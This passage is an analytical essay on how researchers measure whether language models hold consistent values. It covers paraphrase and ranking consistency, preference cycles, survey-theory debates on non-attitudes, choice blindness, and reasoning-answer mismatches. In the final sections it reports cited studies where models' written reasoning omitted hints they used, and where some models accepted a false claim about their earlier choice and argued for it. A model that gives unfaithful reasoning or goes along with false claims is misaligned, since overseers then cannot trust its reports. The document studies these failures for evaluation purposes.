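Someone who thinks euthanasia is morally acceptable will usually also want it to be legal. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured this consistency across related questions on a topic separately from consistency across paraphrases. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, then measured how inconsistently models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered, using a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that compares several distributions at once. With two possible answers, the worst possible score is about 0.46.

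The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and 0.4 on euthanasia. It averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are at least as consistent as people.

This comparison is biased in the models' favor. A person's answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1, while a model's answer can be 60% one way and 40% the other. A person who changes sides between two questions therefore gets a much worse score than a model that goes from 60% to 40%.

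The choice of index also matters for another of their findings, that base models (models before post-training) were mostly more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. A model that is close to 50–50 on every question has almost no divergence between its answers. Shen and colleagues found that most base models had lower divergence than their fine-tuned versions but changed their most probable answer more often.

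A simple index of topic consistency for a rating scale is the share of item pairs whose scored answers are on opposite sides of the midpoint. After the intervention, pattern D has four answers above 3 and three below, so 4 × 3 = 12 of the 28 pairs (43%) conflict. Patterns A and C have no conflicting pairs. Pattern B also has 12, but they come from agreeing with every item, not from mixed views about animals.

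Not every conflicting pair is a contradiction. Moore and colleagues point out that someone may oppose euthanasia morally but not legally. Similarly, a concern about costs could explain some of the conflicts in pattern D, but not those that involve room to move.

### Ratings, choices and free text

If a model has stable preferences and rates one response to a problem above another, it should also pick that response when it has to choose between them. Its own advice on the problem should reflect similar concerns.

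Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested this on 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to conflicts about the use of AI. They used 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Their index for the first two formats is

agreement = share of choices that match the ratings − 0.5

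where a tie in the ratings counts as half a match. For example, a model that chooses the higher-rated response in seven of ten pairs and the lower-rated one in two, with one tie, scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Random choices would score about 0, and perfect agreement 0.5.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compute the index. The median index was 0.23, meaning choices matched ratings about 73% of the time. Ten of the 17 passed all the statistical checks the researchers had set in advance. The index was positive for all 17 in all four collections of situations, so the other seven are not evidence of inconsistency.

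Free-text answers agreed less with ratings and choices than ratings and choices agreed with each other. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten Schwartz values by how strongly each configuration expressed them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. The correlation between the PVQ and free text across 14 configurations was 0.04.

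Some of this disagreement probably comes from errors in scoring the text. The main scoring model found no value in almost half of the free answers, and three human annotators agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed. But scoring errors can't explain a disagreement between ratings and choices. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but rejected that response in all eight comparisons that included it. Its own free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

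The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values behind short decisions in moral dilemmas with those in longer answers, where they asked the model to put its most important arguments first. The correlation was weak for all five small models they tested. It was also weak between long answers with different numbers of arguments.

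Answer formats also differ in whether they include a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time.

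This is strong evidence that the ranking of nationalities depended on the format. It is weaker evidence for Khan and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because a model that has learned to avoid such comparisons would also answer "no preference". A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by asking the model to choose between ten lives in one country and eleven in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose the eleven, whichever country they are in.

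Forced choices can exaggerate a change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of choosing the animal-friendly option from 49% to 51% on every question. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model goes from never choosing that option to always choosing it. A researcher who also collected ratings or token probabilities would see how little had changed.

### Preferences that run in circles

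Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a model judges crowded farms worse than cosmetics testing, cosmetics testing worse than overfishing, and overfishing worse than crowded farms. No ranking can represent these judgments, because each practice would have to be worse than itself. The share of triples that form such a cycle is a simple measure of inconsistency. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

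Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six sets of short stories that differed in severity and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 tests. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 tests, but the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 of them.

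Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs. If a coin toss decided each pair, the choices would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹).

A more serious problem is that the rankings depended on which option came first. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking, or changed which choices were inconsistent with a ranking. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second-least bad in the other. A preference for a position can even produce a perfectly transitive ranking. This happens if a model always picks the first option and the researcher always lists the principles in the same sequence, and reversing that sequence then reverses the ranking.

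When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve tests, four of the five models had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. None of them matched a ranking from any individual test, so the researchers call the result an artifact of averaging. This seems too harsh for averaging over the two option orders, which is a sensible way to remove a preference for a position. Averaging over stories of different severity is harder to justify, because a model may have good reasons to rank a mild betrayal differently from a serious one.

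Random noise could also produce occasional cycles in the preferences of a model with a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this with a stricter condition. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Every tested model violated this condition on every dataset, by more than independent noise around a single ranking could explain.

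Cycles seem to be rarer in more capable models. Across the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), capability correlated at −0.67 with the probability of a cycle on one dataset. Excluding models with a strong preference for one position weakened the correlation slightly, to −0.60. On a second dataset, the correlation among the remaining models was −0.25 and not significant.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles by making an option gradually better. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements each. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. When models compared two statements from the same ladder, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

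The models did much worse when the researchers compared each step with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. The better the step, the more often a model should choose it over the alligator, but GLM-4.5 chose the greatest happiness less often than the second-greatest. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose or stayed level at every step.

One small dip is enough to fail this test, so Ajayi and colleagues also measured the overall trend. But a flat curve passes, so a model that always saves the alligator passes without responding to the person's happiness at all. A model that always picks the first option also passes, because the researchers swap the order of the options and it chooses each step exactly half the time across the two orders.

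Models were usually more consistent when they could reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the share of curves that never fell rose from 41% without reasoning to 59% with it. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models without reasoning, so their results may understate how consistent these models can be.

### Values that go together

In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle. People who care a lot about one value tend to care more about its neighbours and less about the values opposite it. For example, universalism is next to benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and opposite power.

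Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether language models reproduce this structure. They gave six models a 57-item version of the PVQ 300 times with each of five prompts, with all the items in one session each time. They calculated how the values correlated across sessions, drew a map with strongly correlated values close together, and measured how much this map differed from one based on 53,472 people.

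With a basic prompt for ratings alone, the distance was between 0.42 and 0.92. With a prompt to answer as a person who held one particular value, the distance fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. The model rated that value highest, neighbouring values almost as high and distant values lower, although the prompt mentioned only that value.

Rozen and colleagues report that answers to the basic prompt varied very little between sessions, which left little besides noise to correlate. The poor result for this prompt therefore doesn't show that the models' values were incoherent.

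The circle is more useful for checking a change in one model. If training really increased universalism, we would expect benevolence and self-direction, its neighbours, to rise more than power and achievement, which lie opposite. A simple index is

fit = average change in neighbouring values − average change in opposite values

If the two neighbouring values rise by 0.3 and 0.1 and the two opposite values fall by 0.4 and 0.2, the index is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. If the model simply rated all four values higher by the same amount, the index would be zero.

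A positive index is still weak evidence of a lasting change, because the prompts Rozen and colleagues used would also produce a positive index. Models have learned which values people tend to hold together, and an instruction to play a certain person is enough to make their answers reflect this pattern. A negative or zero index is also hard to interpret, since nobody has shown that a change in a model's values must follow the human pattern.

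### Whether training makes a model more consistent

When a model gives many contradictory answers after an intervention, the intervention may not be the cause. If 20% of paraphrase pairs disagree both before and after fine-tuning, the contradictions are part of the model's usual behaviour. They make a change in values harder to measure, but they aren't specific evidence against it. The researcher therefore needs to measure each index of inconsistency before and after the intervention, and also after a control intervention.

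The invented model has no conflicting pairs at first only because it rates every item 3.0, the neutral midpoint. Any intervention that moves it off the midpoint can create conflicts. In pattern D, the share of conflicting pairs rises from zero to 43%, but part of that rise may only reveal existing differences between the items that did not show in the neutral answers.

Findings differ on whether training usually increases consistency. Moore and colleagues mostly found fine-tuned models less consistent, while Nair and Wang found modest gains from post-training. The website for *Incoherent Values?* reports a much larger gain for GLM-4.5. Only 10% of the base version's curves never fell, compared with 71% to 80% of the post-trained version's. These studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish a general rule.

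*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of answers becoming steadier without the intended change. The researchers fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labeled with its writer's classification as high or low on five personality traits, to make a model take on any of the 32 possible combinations of traits. They then had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each of these 32 personalities and compared three ways of asking the questions.

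The variance of the answers fell by about 15% to 33% after fine-tuning, but no model matched more than 3 of the 32 personalities on all five traits. Guessing would match one on average and at least three about 8% of the time. The researchers tested dozens of model versions, so some could have matched three by chance. Gemma-7B also matched three before any fine-tuning.

Matching all five traits is a demanding standard. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time would match only about three full profiles, so the essays may have taught the models something about individual traits. But the result does not support the claim that fine-tuning installed the target personalities.

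Rajput and colleagues interpret the lower variance as greater reliability. But they calculated the variance across the 32 personalities, so the decrease could mean that the fine-tuned models distinguished less between the personalities they were supposed to play. A model that played all of them perfectly, answering 5 as the 16 who are high in a trait and 1 as the 16 who are low, would have a variance of 4. A model that ignored the instructions and always answered 3 would have a variance of zero.

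Even a real rise in consistency can have causes other than the intended change. A fine-tuned model might learn to give the same cautious answer to every question, or become more consistent in expressing a value that nobody meant to strengthen. Consistency supports a claim of changed values only if the answers also moved in the intended direction and still depend on the question's content.

### Contradictions halfway through a change

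Greater inconsistency is not always a sign of failure either. Suppose a model starts out disagreeing with every wording of a statement, and training makes it agree with one wording after another. If it has switched on a share q of many wordings, the probability that two randomly chosen wordings get different answers is

mismatch rate = 2q(1 − q)

The mismatch rate is zero at the start, 50% when half the wordings have switched, and zero again when all of them have. It is 18% both when 10% of the wordings have switched and when 90% have, so the researcher also has to look at which answer the model now gives to most wordings to tell whether the change has barely begun or is nearly complete.

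This is an argument, not an empirical finding. Rajput and colleagues compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results cannot show what happened during it. The change could also happen without any rise in inconsistency. If the probability of agreeing rises from 20% to 80% at the same pace for every wording, the most probable answers all switch at the same time and the mismatch rate stays at zero.

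To test whether an unfinished change explains the contradictions, researchers could save copies of the model during training and give each copy the same paraphrases. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances repeatedly during post-training, and similar data would show whether the answers switch one by one or all at once. If the change is unfinished, almost all the switches should go from the old answer to the new one, and further training of the same kind should reduce the contradictions. If answers keep switching in both directions, or the contradictions persist however long the training continues, an unfinished change is no longer a good explanation.

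## Whether inconsistent answers show that there is no value to change

An unfinished change is a charitable explanation for contradictory answers. A sceptic would say that the model has no value of the kind the questionnaire is about, so the intervention had nothing to change. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A model that has a value gives coherent answers to questions about it.
2. This model's answers are incoherent.
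3. An intervention can change a value only if the model already had it.

The first two premises imply that the model has no such value. With the third, they imply that nothing could have changed.

The third premise matters less than it seems, because an intervention could also create a value. If a model's answers were random before fine-tuning and almost all favour animals afterwards, its disposition has changed. The sceptic must therefore show that the answers are still incoherent after the intervention. The other two premises are harder to judge. Political scientists have argued over similar ones for sixty years, because people's survey answers are unstable too.

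### People who answer without an opinion

In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans about the same policy issues three times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many of these people had no opinion and picked an answer anyway. Such answers are known as *non-attitudes*.

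Unstable answers alone don't show that there is no value to change, since people may have changed their minds. Converse's evidence against this was that answers fluctuated without gradually drifting. When people answered the same questions three times, two years apart, their first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted, the first answers would have been worse predictors. For example, if answers two years apart correlated 0.5, answers four years apart would correlate only about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

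Converse explained this with a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted less well for less abstract issues.

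He also responded to the objection that the questions caused the unstable answers. People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers to the standard questions about it, so the questions seemed to work well enough for people who had an opinion.

Language models can give answers that don't reflect any underlying state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which models report a secret choice among ten options. When the conversation contained no such choice, the models' answers were spread across the ten options, which earlier researchers had interpreted as drifting beliefs. When the conversation did contain one, both models reported it correctly in all 160 cases. The game clearly distinguishes an absent state from a present one, but it doesn't show that models lack values, because a value could be stored in a model's weights,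 while a secret choice made during one conversation could not.

### Blaming the questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Achen argued that people have stable opinions but report them inconsistently because the questions and answer options are vague. He estimated the size of this measurement error and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

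If Converse were right, some kinds of people should give much less stable answers than others, but Achen found only slight differences. He also thought a habit of agreeing was an unlikely explanation for the stability that remained after correcting for error. Giving liberal answers to both civil rights questions meant agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other, yet after the correction, the answers to these two questions were among the most strongly correlated.

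Later evidence weakens the first of these arguments. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites work that measured political knowledge directly and found that better-informed people do give more stable answers. It also criticizes "measurement error" as little more than a name for unexplained variation. Achen's statistics can estimate the size of the error but can't show whether the question or the respondent causes it.

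The correlations over time don't settle the dispute, because both views imply that they stay level. An invented example shows how hard the two views are to tell apart. Each question has two answers, and opinion is evenly split. In one population, everyone has an opinion and gives it 80% of the time, independently each time. In the other, 36% of people never change their answer and 64% toss a coin each time. In both populations, the correlation between answers to the same question at any two times is 0.36.

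| Number of interviews | Same answer every time, if everyone has an opinion | Same answer every time, if 64% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 36% |

The two populations produce every pattern of answers equally often over two or three interviews, and start to differ only when there is a fourth. Converse had three interviews, so he could not distinguish the two populations by their patterns of answers.

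### Averaging over many questions

Another way to separate real opinions from absent ones is to ask more questions on the same subject. In the first invented population, opinion accounts for 36% of the variance in a single answer and error for 64%, so answers to one question correlate 0.36 between interviews. Averaging twenty questions that depend on the same opinion leaves the opinion's share alone and divides the error by twenty:

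correlation between the averages = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64/20) = 0.92

If nobody had an opinion, both averages would reflect only chance, and the correlation between them would be zero however many questions were asked.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers over many items in real survey data and found that the averages were much more stable than single answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, count this among the evidence that ordinary people have genuine preferences. The finding is also evidence against the sceptic's second premise, since answers that look incoherent one at a time can be coherent together.

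However, averaging does not settle the case against Converse, because he did not claim that nobody has opinions. Suppose the same 36% of people have firm opinions on all twenty questions, always on the same side, and the rest toss a coin each time. The correlation between averages is again 0.92, because the coin-tossers' averages all fall near the middle and hardly affect the correlation. To tell the populations apart, a researcher has to look at individuals. If everyone has an opinion, most people will pick one side on about 16 of the 20 questions. In the mixed population, some people will pick the same side all 20 times, and most of the others will pick each side about 10 times.

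Some evidence suggests that averaging works for language models too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a paraphrased version of an 18-item questionnaire, ten times each. The models' 32 scale scores on the paraphrased items correlated at r = 0.99 with their original scores and differed from them by an average of 0.15 points, even though single answers often change when an item is reworded. But the paraphrases kept each item's keying, so a tendency to agree would have carried over too. A difference of 0.15 points is also not negligible for a researcher studying a rise of half a point.

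A sceptic might say that the model in pattern D of the invented example has no view about animals at all. The researcher could test this with a hundred new items, half of them reverse-keyed. If the answers vary as much as the changes in pattern D, their average will have a standard error of 0.14. An average near 3.5 would then indicate that the model has a general concern for animals despite its contradictory answers, and an average near 3.0 would support the sceptic's claim. A model with a general concern for animals could still have no view about some particular topics, such as fish.

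### Answers made up on the spot

Zaller and Feldman reject Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person with an opinion has one fixed position. They think that most people have reasons to favour each side of an issue (*considerations*) and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts and earlier questions make some considerations more likely to come to mind.

One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. Zaller and Feldman think both answers rested on real concerns, rather than on guessing or a misunderstanding of the question.

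Their evidence comes from a survey that asked people what went through their minds as they answered. Depending on the issue, 36% to 49% of people showed some ambivalence when they gave their thoughts after answering, and about 75% did when they had to discuss the issue first. People whose thoughts all favoured one side also gave more stable answers. On job guarantees, 91% of these people took the same side in both interviews, compared with 50% of those whose thoughts were evenly balanced, a group of only seven.

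Conflict within one interview hardly predicted whether someone's answer would change by the next. Like the teacher, people could be perfectly consistent in one interview and equally consistent on the opposite side in the next. A researcher who gives a model all the items in just one session could miss this kind of inconsistency.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, the sceptic's first premise is false. Someone with 80% of their considerations on one side will often contradict themselves, but in the long run they will take that side 80% of the time. Zaller and Feldman describe attitude change as a shift in the mix of considerations. So if an intervention moved a model's answers from 50% to 70% in favour of animals, the model's disposition would have changed, even though it would still contradict itself often.

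The theory has problems of its own. It predicts that people who think about an issue first should give more stable answers, because they draw on more considerations. They didn't, and less politically aware people became less stable. (The comparison was flawed, since only the people who were not told to think first could say that they had no interest in the issue.)

Jenke and King found more evidence against a simple version of the theory. In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice within minutes, with other questions in between, and an average of 23% changed their answer. If shifting considerations were the main cause, bringing the same consideration to mind before the question each time should have made the answers more stable, but it made almost no difference. The results didn't support Achen's explanation either, because improving the wording of four questions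 had no significant effect on stability.

Jenke and King conclude that people's choices are partly random even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and had them vote in four contests. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people split their votes. Some may have been hedging or not paying attention, but the figure was similar or higher in versions where the researchers checked whether people had understood the instructions.

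A mismatch rate of 23% would result if everyone gave their preferred answer 87% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.23). It would also result if 46% of people answered by coin toss and the rest never changed their answers, so the rate alone cannot refute Converse. Jenke and King also concede that stored preferences and judgments formed when needed are observationally equivalent.

### Defending the opposite answer

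Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a more striking failure of consistency in moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). They then used a hidden strip of paper to reverse two of the statements before the participants read some of their answers aloud and explained them. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

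Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31%. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

Although a sceptic could take this as evidence of non-attitudes, people noticed more often when their original ratings were more extreme, which suggests that at least some of the ratings reflected real opinions. This is not certain, because reversing a statement also changes an extreme opinion by more, which may make the change easier to notice. Accepting a false record of one's answer also differs from giving contradictory answers unprompted. People may have trusted the form more than their memory, and those who did notice usually assumed they had misread something.

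If failing such a check proves that someone lacks the value in question, most of these participants had no moral view on at least one issue they had just rated. A sceptic can consistently accept this, but the argument then applies to people as much as to language models. Anyone who thinks these people did have moral views on those issues has to reject the first premise.

The explanations may also influence later answers. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to prefer an option that an experimenter has falsely presented as their choice. Asking for a justification is therefore not a neutral way to find out whether someone already held an opinion.

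### The human ratings used to train models

Unstable human answers also matter for language models because developers train models on people's ratings of responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, giving one 100 and the other 0.

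Ghafouri and colleagues sort inconsistent ratings into non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artifacts, and genuine but unsettled preferences. They classified 25 of 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentage doesn't apply to ratings in general. In a second dataset, 71% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by no more than 15 points out of 100.

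The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of what someone could have a preference about. They classified the ratings of the greeting as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. They classified ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as constructed, because that answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The distinction is reasonable, but the ratings alone would not have separated the two cases.

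A model trained on such ratings could still have values. Random errors largely cancel out over many raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues found a systematic difference that would not cancel out. Less consistent raters judged content to be 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Training on everyone's ratings might therefore make a model more permissive rather than incoherent, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not train models to test this.

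### What is different about a language model

Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, using a fresh context each time so that it has no memory of its earlier answers. This removes the obstacle that Converse and Achen faced. A hundred answers will usually include between 72 and 88 for one side of an item if the model picks that side 80% of the time, and between 40 and 60 if it picks at random.

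In the invented example, the average answer to every item was 3.0 before the intervention. A model that chose 3 every time would produce this average, and so would one that picked each number from 1 to 5 equally often. The first has a stable neutral answer, while the second probably has a non-attitude. The standard deviation of single answers distinguishes them, because it is 0 for the first model and 1.41 for the second.

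Repeating a question isn't enough to show that a model holds a value, because the sampling settings or a preference for option A can also make an answer look firm. Researchers still have to vary the wording and the order of the options before they treat a stable answer as evidence of a value, or a variable answer as evidence that the model lacks it.

Another difference is that the teacher's conflicting considerations all belonged to one person, while a language model can play characters with quite different values when a prompt asks for them. Even without such a prompt, its answers might come from a mixture of characters.

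Suppose a model answers as someone who cares about animals in 70% of sessions and as someone who doesn't in the other 30%, and each character is perfectly consistent. Two answers from the same session will always agree, but two from different sessions will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A researcher who asks each item in a fresh context will see only the 58% agreement, and may conclude that the model has no coherent view.

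Asking several items per session would reveal the mixture, but answers within a session might also agree because the earlier ones are in the model's context. To check for this, the researcher could begin some sessions with an answer that the model did not give. If the later answers agree with it, the agreement within sessions is weak evidence of a consistent character.

An intervention that raised the caring character's share from 70% to 90% would resemble the shift in considerations that Zaller and Feldman describe. Whether it changed the model's values depends on how stable the new share is. If the share stays near 90% across many topics and situations, the model's disposition has changed, even though one session in ten still contradicts the rest. The intervention has mainly changed which character answers the questionnaire if adding a sentence about an unrelated job brings the share back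 to 70%.

The sceptic would have a strong case if three things were true after the intervention: answers to each item remained close to random whatever the wording or option order, the average over many new items stayed at the midpoint, and answers within a session agreed no more often than answers from different sessions. A few contradictory answers on an eight-item scale are far weaker evidence, because people with real opinions also give contradictory answers.

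## When the written reasoning and the answer disagree

The checks so far compare a model's answers with one another. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare each answer with that reasoning too. Suppose a model is rating the invented statement "Sparing animals pain is worth paying more for food." It writes that preventing pain matters more than saving money and that it strongly agrees, but then answers 1, which means "strongly disagree". This is a *reasoning-answer mismatch*, in which the written reasoning points to a different answer from the one the model gives.

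When a model's written reasoning and its answer disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to the model's values, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Both can be poor guides even when they agree, because a model can write plausible reasons that played no part in producing its answer.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, distinguishes two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is *consistent* with an answer if the answer follows from it, and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can check consistency from a transcript alone, but to check faithfulness they have to intervene, for example by slipping a hint into the question and seeing whether the model uses it without mentioning it. Santano cites earlier work in which models' reasoning mentioned such hints in fewer than 20% of the cases where the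 models had used them.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) use "faithfulness" differently, to mean agreement between reasoning and answer. They warn that their measure is not a complete test of what happens inside the model.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a test of faithfulness that would suit value questions. The researcher changes the factors presented as decisive in the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model agrees with paying more for food "because the extra cost is small", it should agree less when the statement is edited so that food would cost three times as much. If it agrees just as strongly at any price, the small cost was probably not the reason.

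People can give consistent reasons for answers they never gave. When Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's moral statements, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the explanations and estimated each speaker's position. Their estimates correlated 0.71 with the false position when participants had accepted a reversal, and 0.59 with the real position when the answer had not been altered. So the raters could infer the recorded answer at least as well from an invented explanation as from an ordinary one.

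Some language models do the same. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two responses and explain why, then told them they had preferred the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 first called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same response as focused and clear. The second explanation fits the choice the model was defending, so a consistency check would pass it.

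DeepSeek-R1's objections depended partly on rereading the reasons in its first answer. When that answer contained only the choice, the model accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the answer included reasons. Six other models still objected almost every time without the reasons.

The order of reasoning and answer also matters, because an explanation written after an answer cannot have produced it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterwards. Another model classified their reasons as consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) or deontological (about rules and duties, such as treating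 everyone equally).

Models that chose before reasoning gave more consequentialist reasons but saved fewer people. About 62% of the reasons given after a choice were consequentialist, compared with 53% of those given before. Reasoning before a choice was therefore almost evenly split on average, although Samway and colleagues say it tends to favour deontological principles. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

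Reasons given before a choice also correlated more strongly with the choices across models. This suggests that they are more faithful than explanations given afterwards, although, as Samway and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation can't establish that the reasons caused the choices. In any case, if a researcher asks for the rating first before fine-tuning and the reasons first after it, both the ratings and the reasons may change even if the model has not.

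### Six types of mismatch

Santano distinguishes six types of mismatch and checks for them in a fixed order, so that each transcript gets the first label that fits.

| Order | Type | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or never engages with it |
| 2 | Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions |
| 3 | Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion |
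| 4 | Reasoning reversal | The reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer expresses another |
| 5 | Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised |
| 6 | Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have led to that particular answer |

The invented model that strongly agreed about the price of food and then answered 1 is an example of reasoning reversal. Reasoning would be contradictory if a model wrote that testing cosmetics on animals is never acceptable, then wrote that it is acceptable whenever it prevents allergies, and answered 3. Reasoning would be perfunctory if a model asked about legal protection for fish wrote only "Fish can be hurt" and answered 5.

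An answer matches the written reasoning if it follows from the conclusion, even if the reasoning first expresses doubt or discusses both sides at length. The answer can be a single number. The boundaries between the types are blurry, though. Santano's example of perfunctory reasoning, one sentence that restates the task, also fits the definition of absent reasoning.

On a rating scale, the size of a mismatch also matters. Someone could read the reasoning with the answer removed, as Hall and colleagues' raters did, and estimate the rating it supports. An answer of 5 after reasoning that supports a 4 is a much smaller problem than an answer of 1.

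Santano automated the check by having Claude Opus 4.6 read transcripts and apply the six labels. To test this scanner, Santano assembled 60 transcripts, some altered by hand to create a mismatch. Of the mismatches the scanner reported, 96% were real (its precision), and it found 71% of the mismatches present (its recall). Recall was 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader and 39% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

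The scanner correctly identified none of the five transcripts with contradictory reasoning. This is a problem for anyone studying changes in values, because a model whose training has only partly changed its views could well argue for both the old view and the new one.

The benchmark is also too small to estimate the scanner's error rates precisely. The scanner passed all 15 consistent transcripts, but a scanner that wrongly flags 18% of such transcripts would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty. All 60 transcripts came from one model taking one safety test, so the scanner may do better or worse on other models or tests.

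Santano then scanned transcripts of three models taking other safety tests and found mismatch rates from 0% to 26%. The 0% means little because it comes from a test with a single scenario. Two of the three models had more mismatches on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about the models' own situation, it reached 26% for Gemini and was 12% to 17% for DeepSeek, but only 2% to 7% for gpt-oss-120b.

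Santano suggests that models treat reasoning as a formality when they only have to give a letter. That may be true, but in most of the mismatches the reasoning was missing or perfunctory, and some of these cases probably reflect what the model's developer lets users see. Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning. The scanner also flagged one DeepSeek transcript that contained no reasoning, and therefore nothing that could contradict the answer.

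There were also real reversals. In one, Gemini had to say which stage of its development a piece of text came from. In the summary of its reasoning, it favoured pretraining earlier on and evaluation at the end, but it answered "pretraining".

A questionnaire that asks for one number per item resembles multiple choice, so researchers should expect many answers with little or no reasoning. They should count reversals separately, because these mismatches bear most directly on whether a rating reflects a value.

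### What can move after an intervention

Suppose that in one sample before fine-tuning, the model reasons that it is not worth paying more for food to spare animals pain, and answers 2. After fine-tuning, four outcomes are possible.

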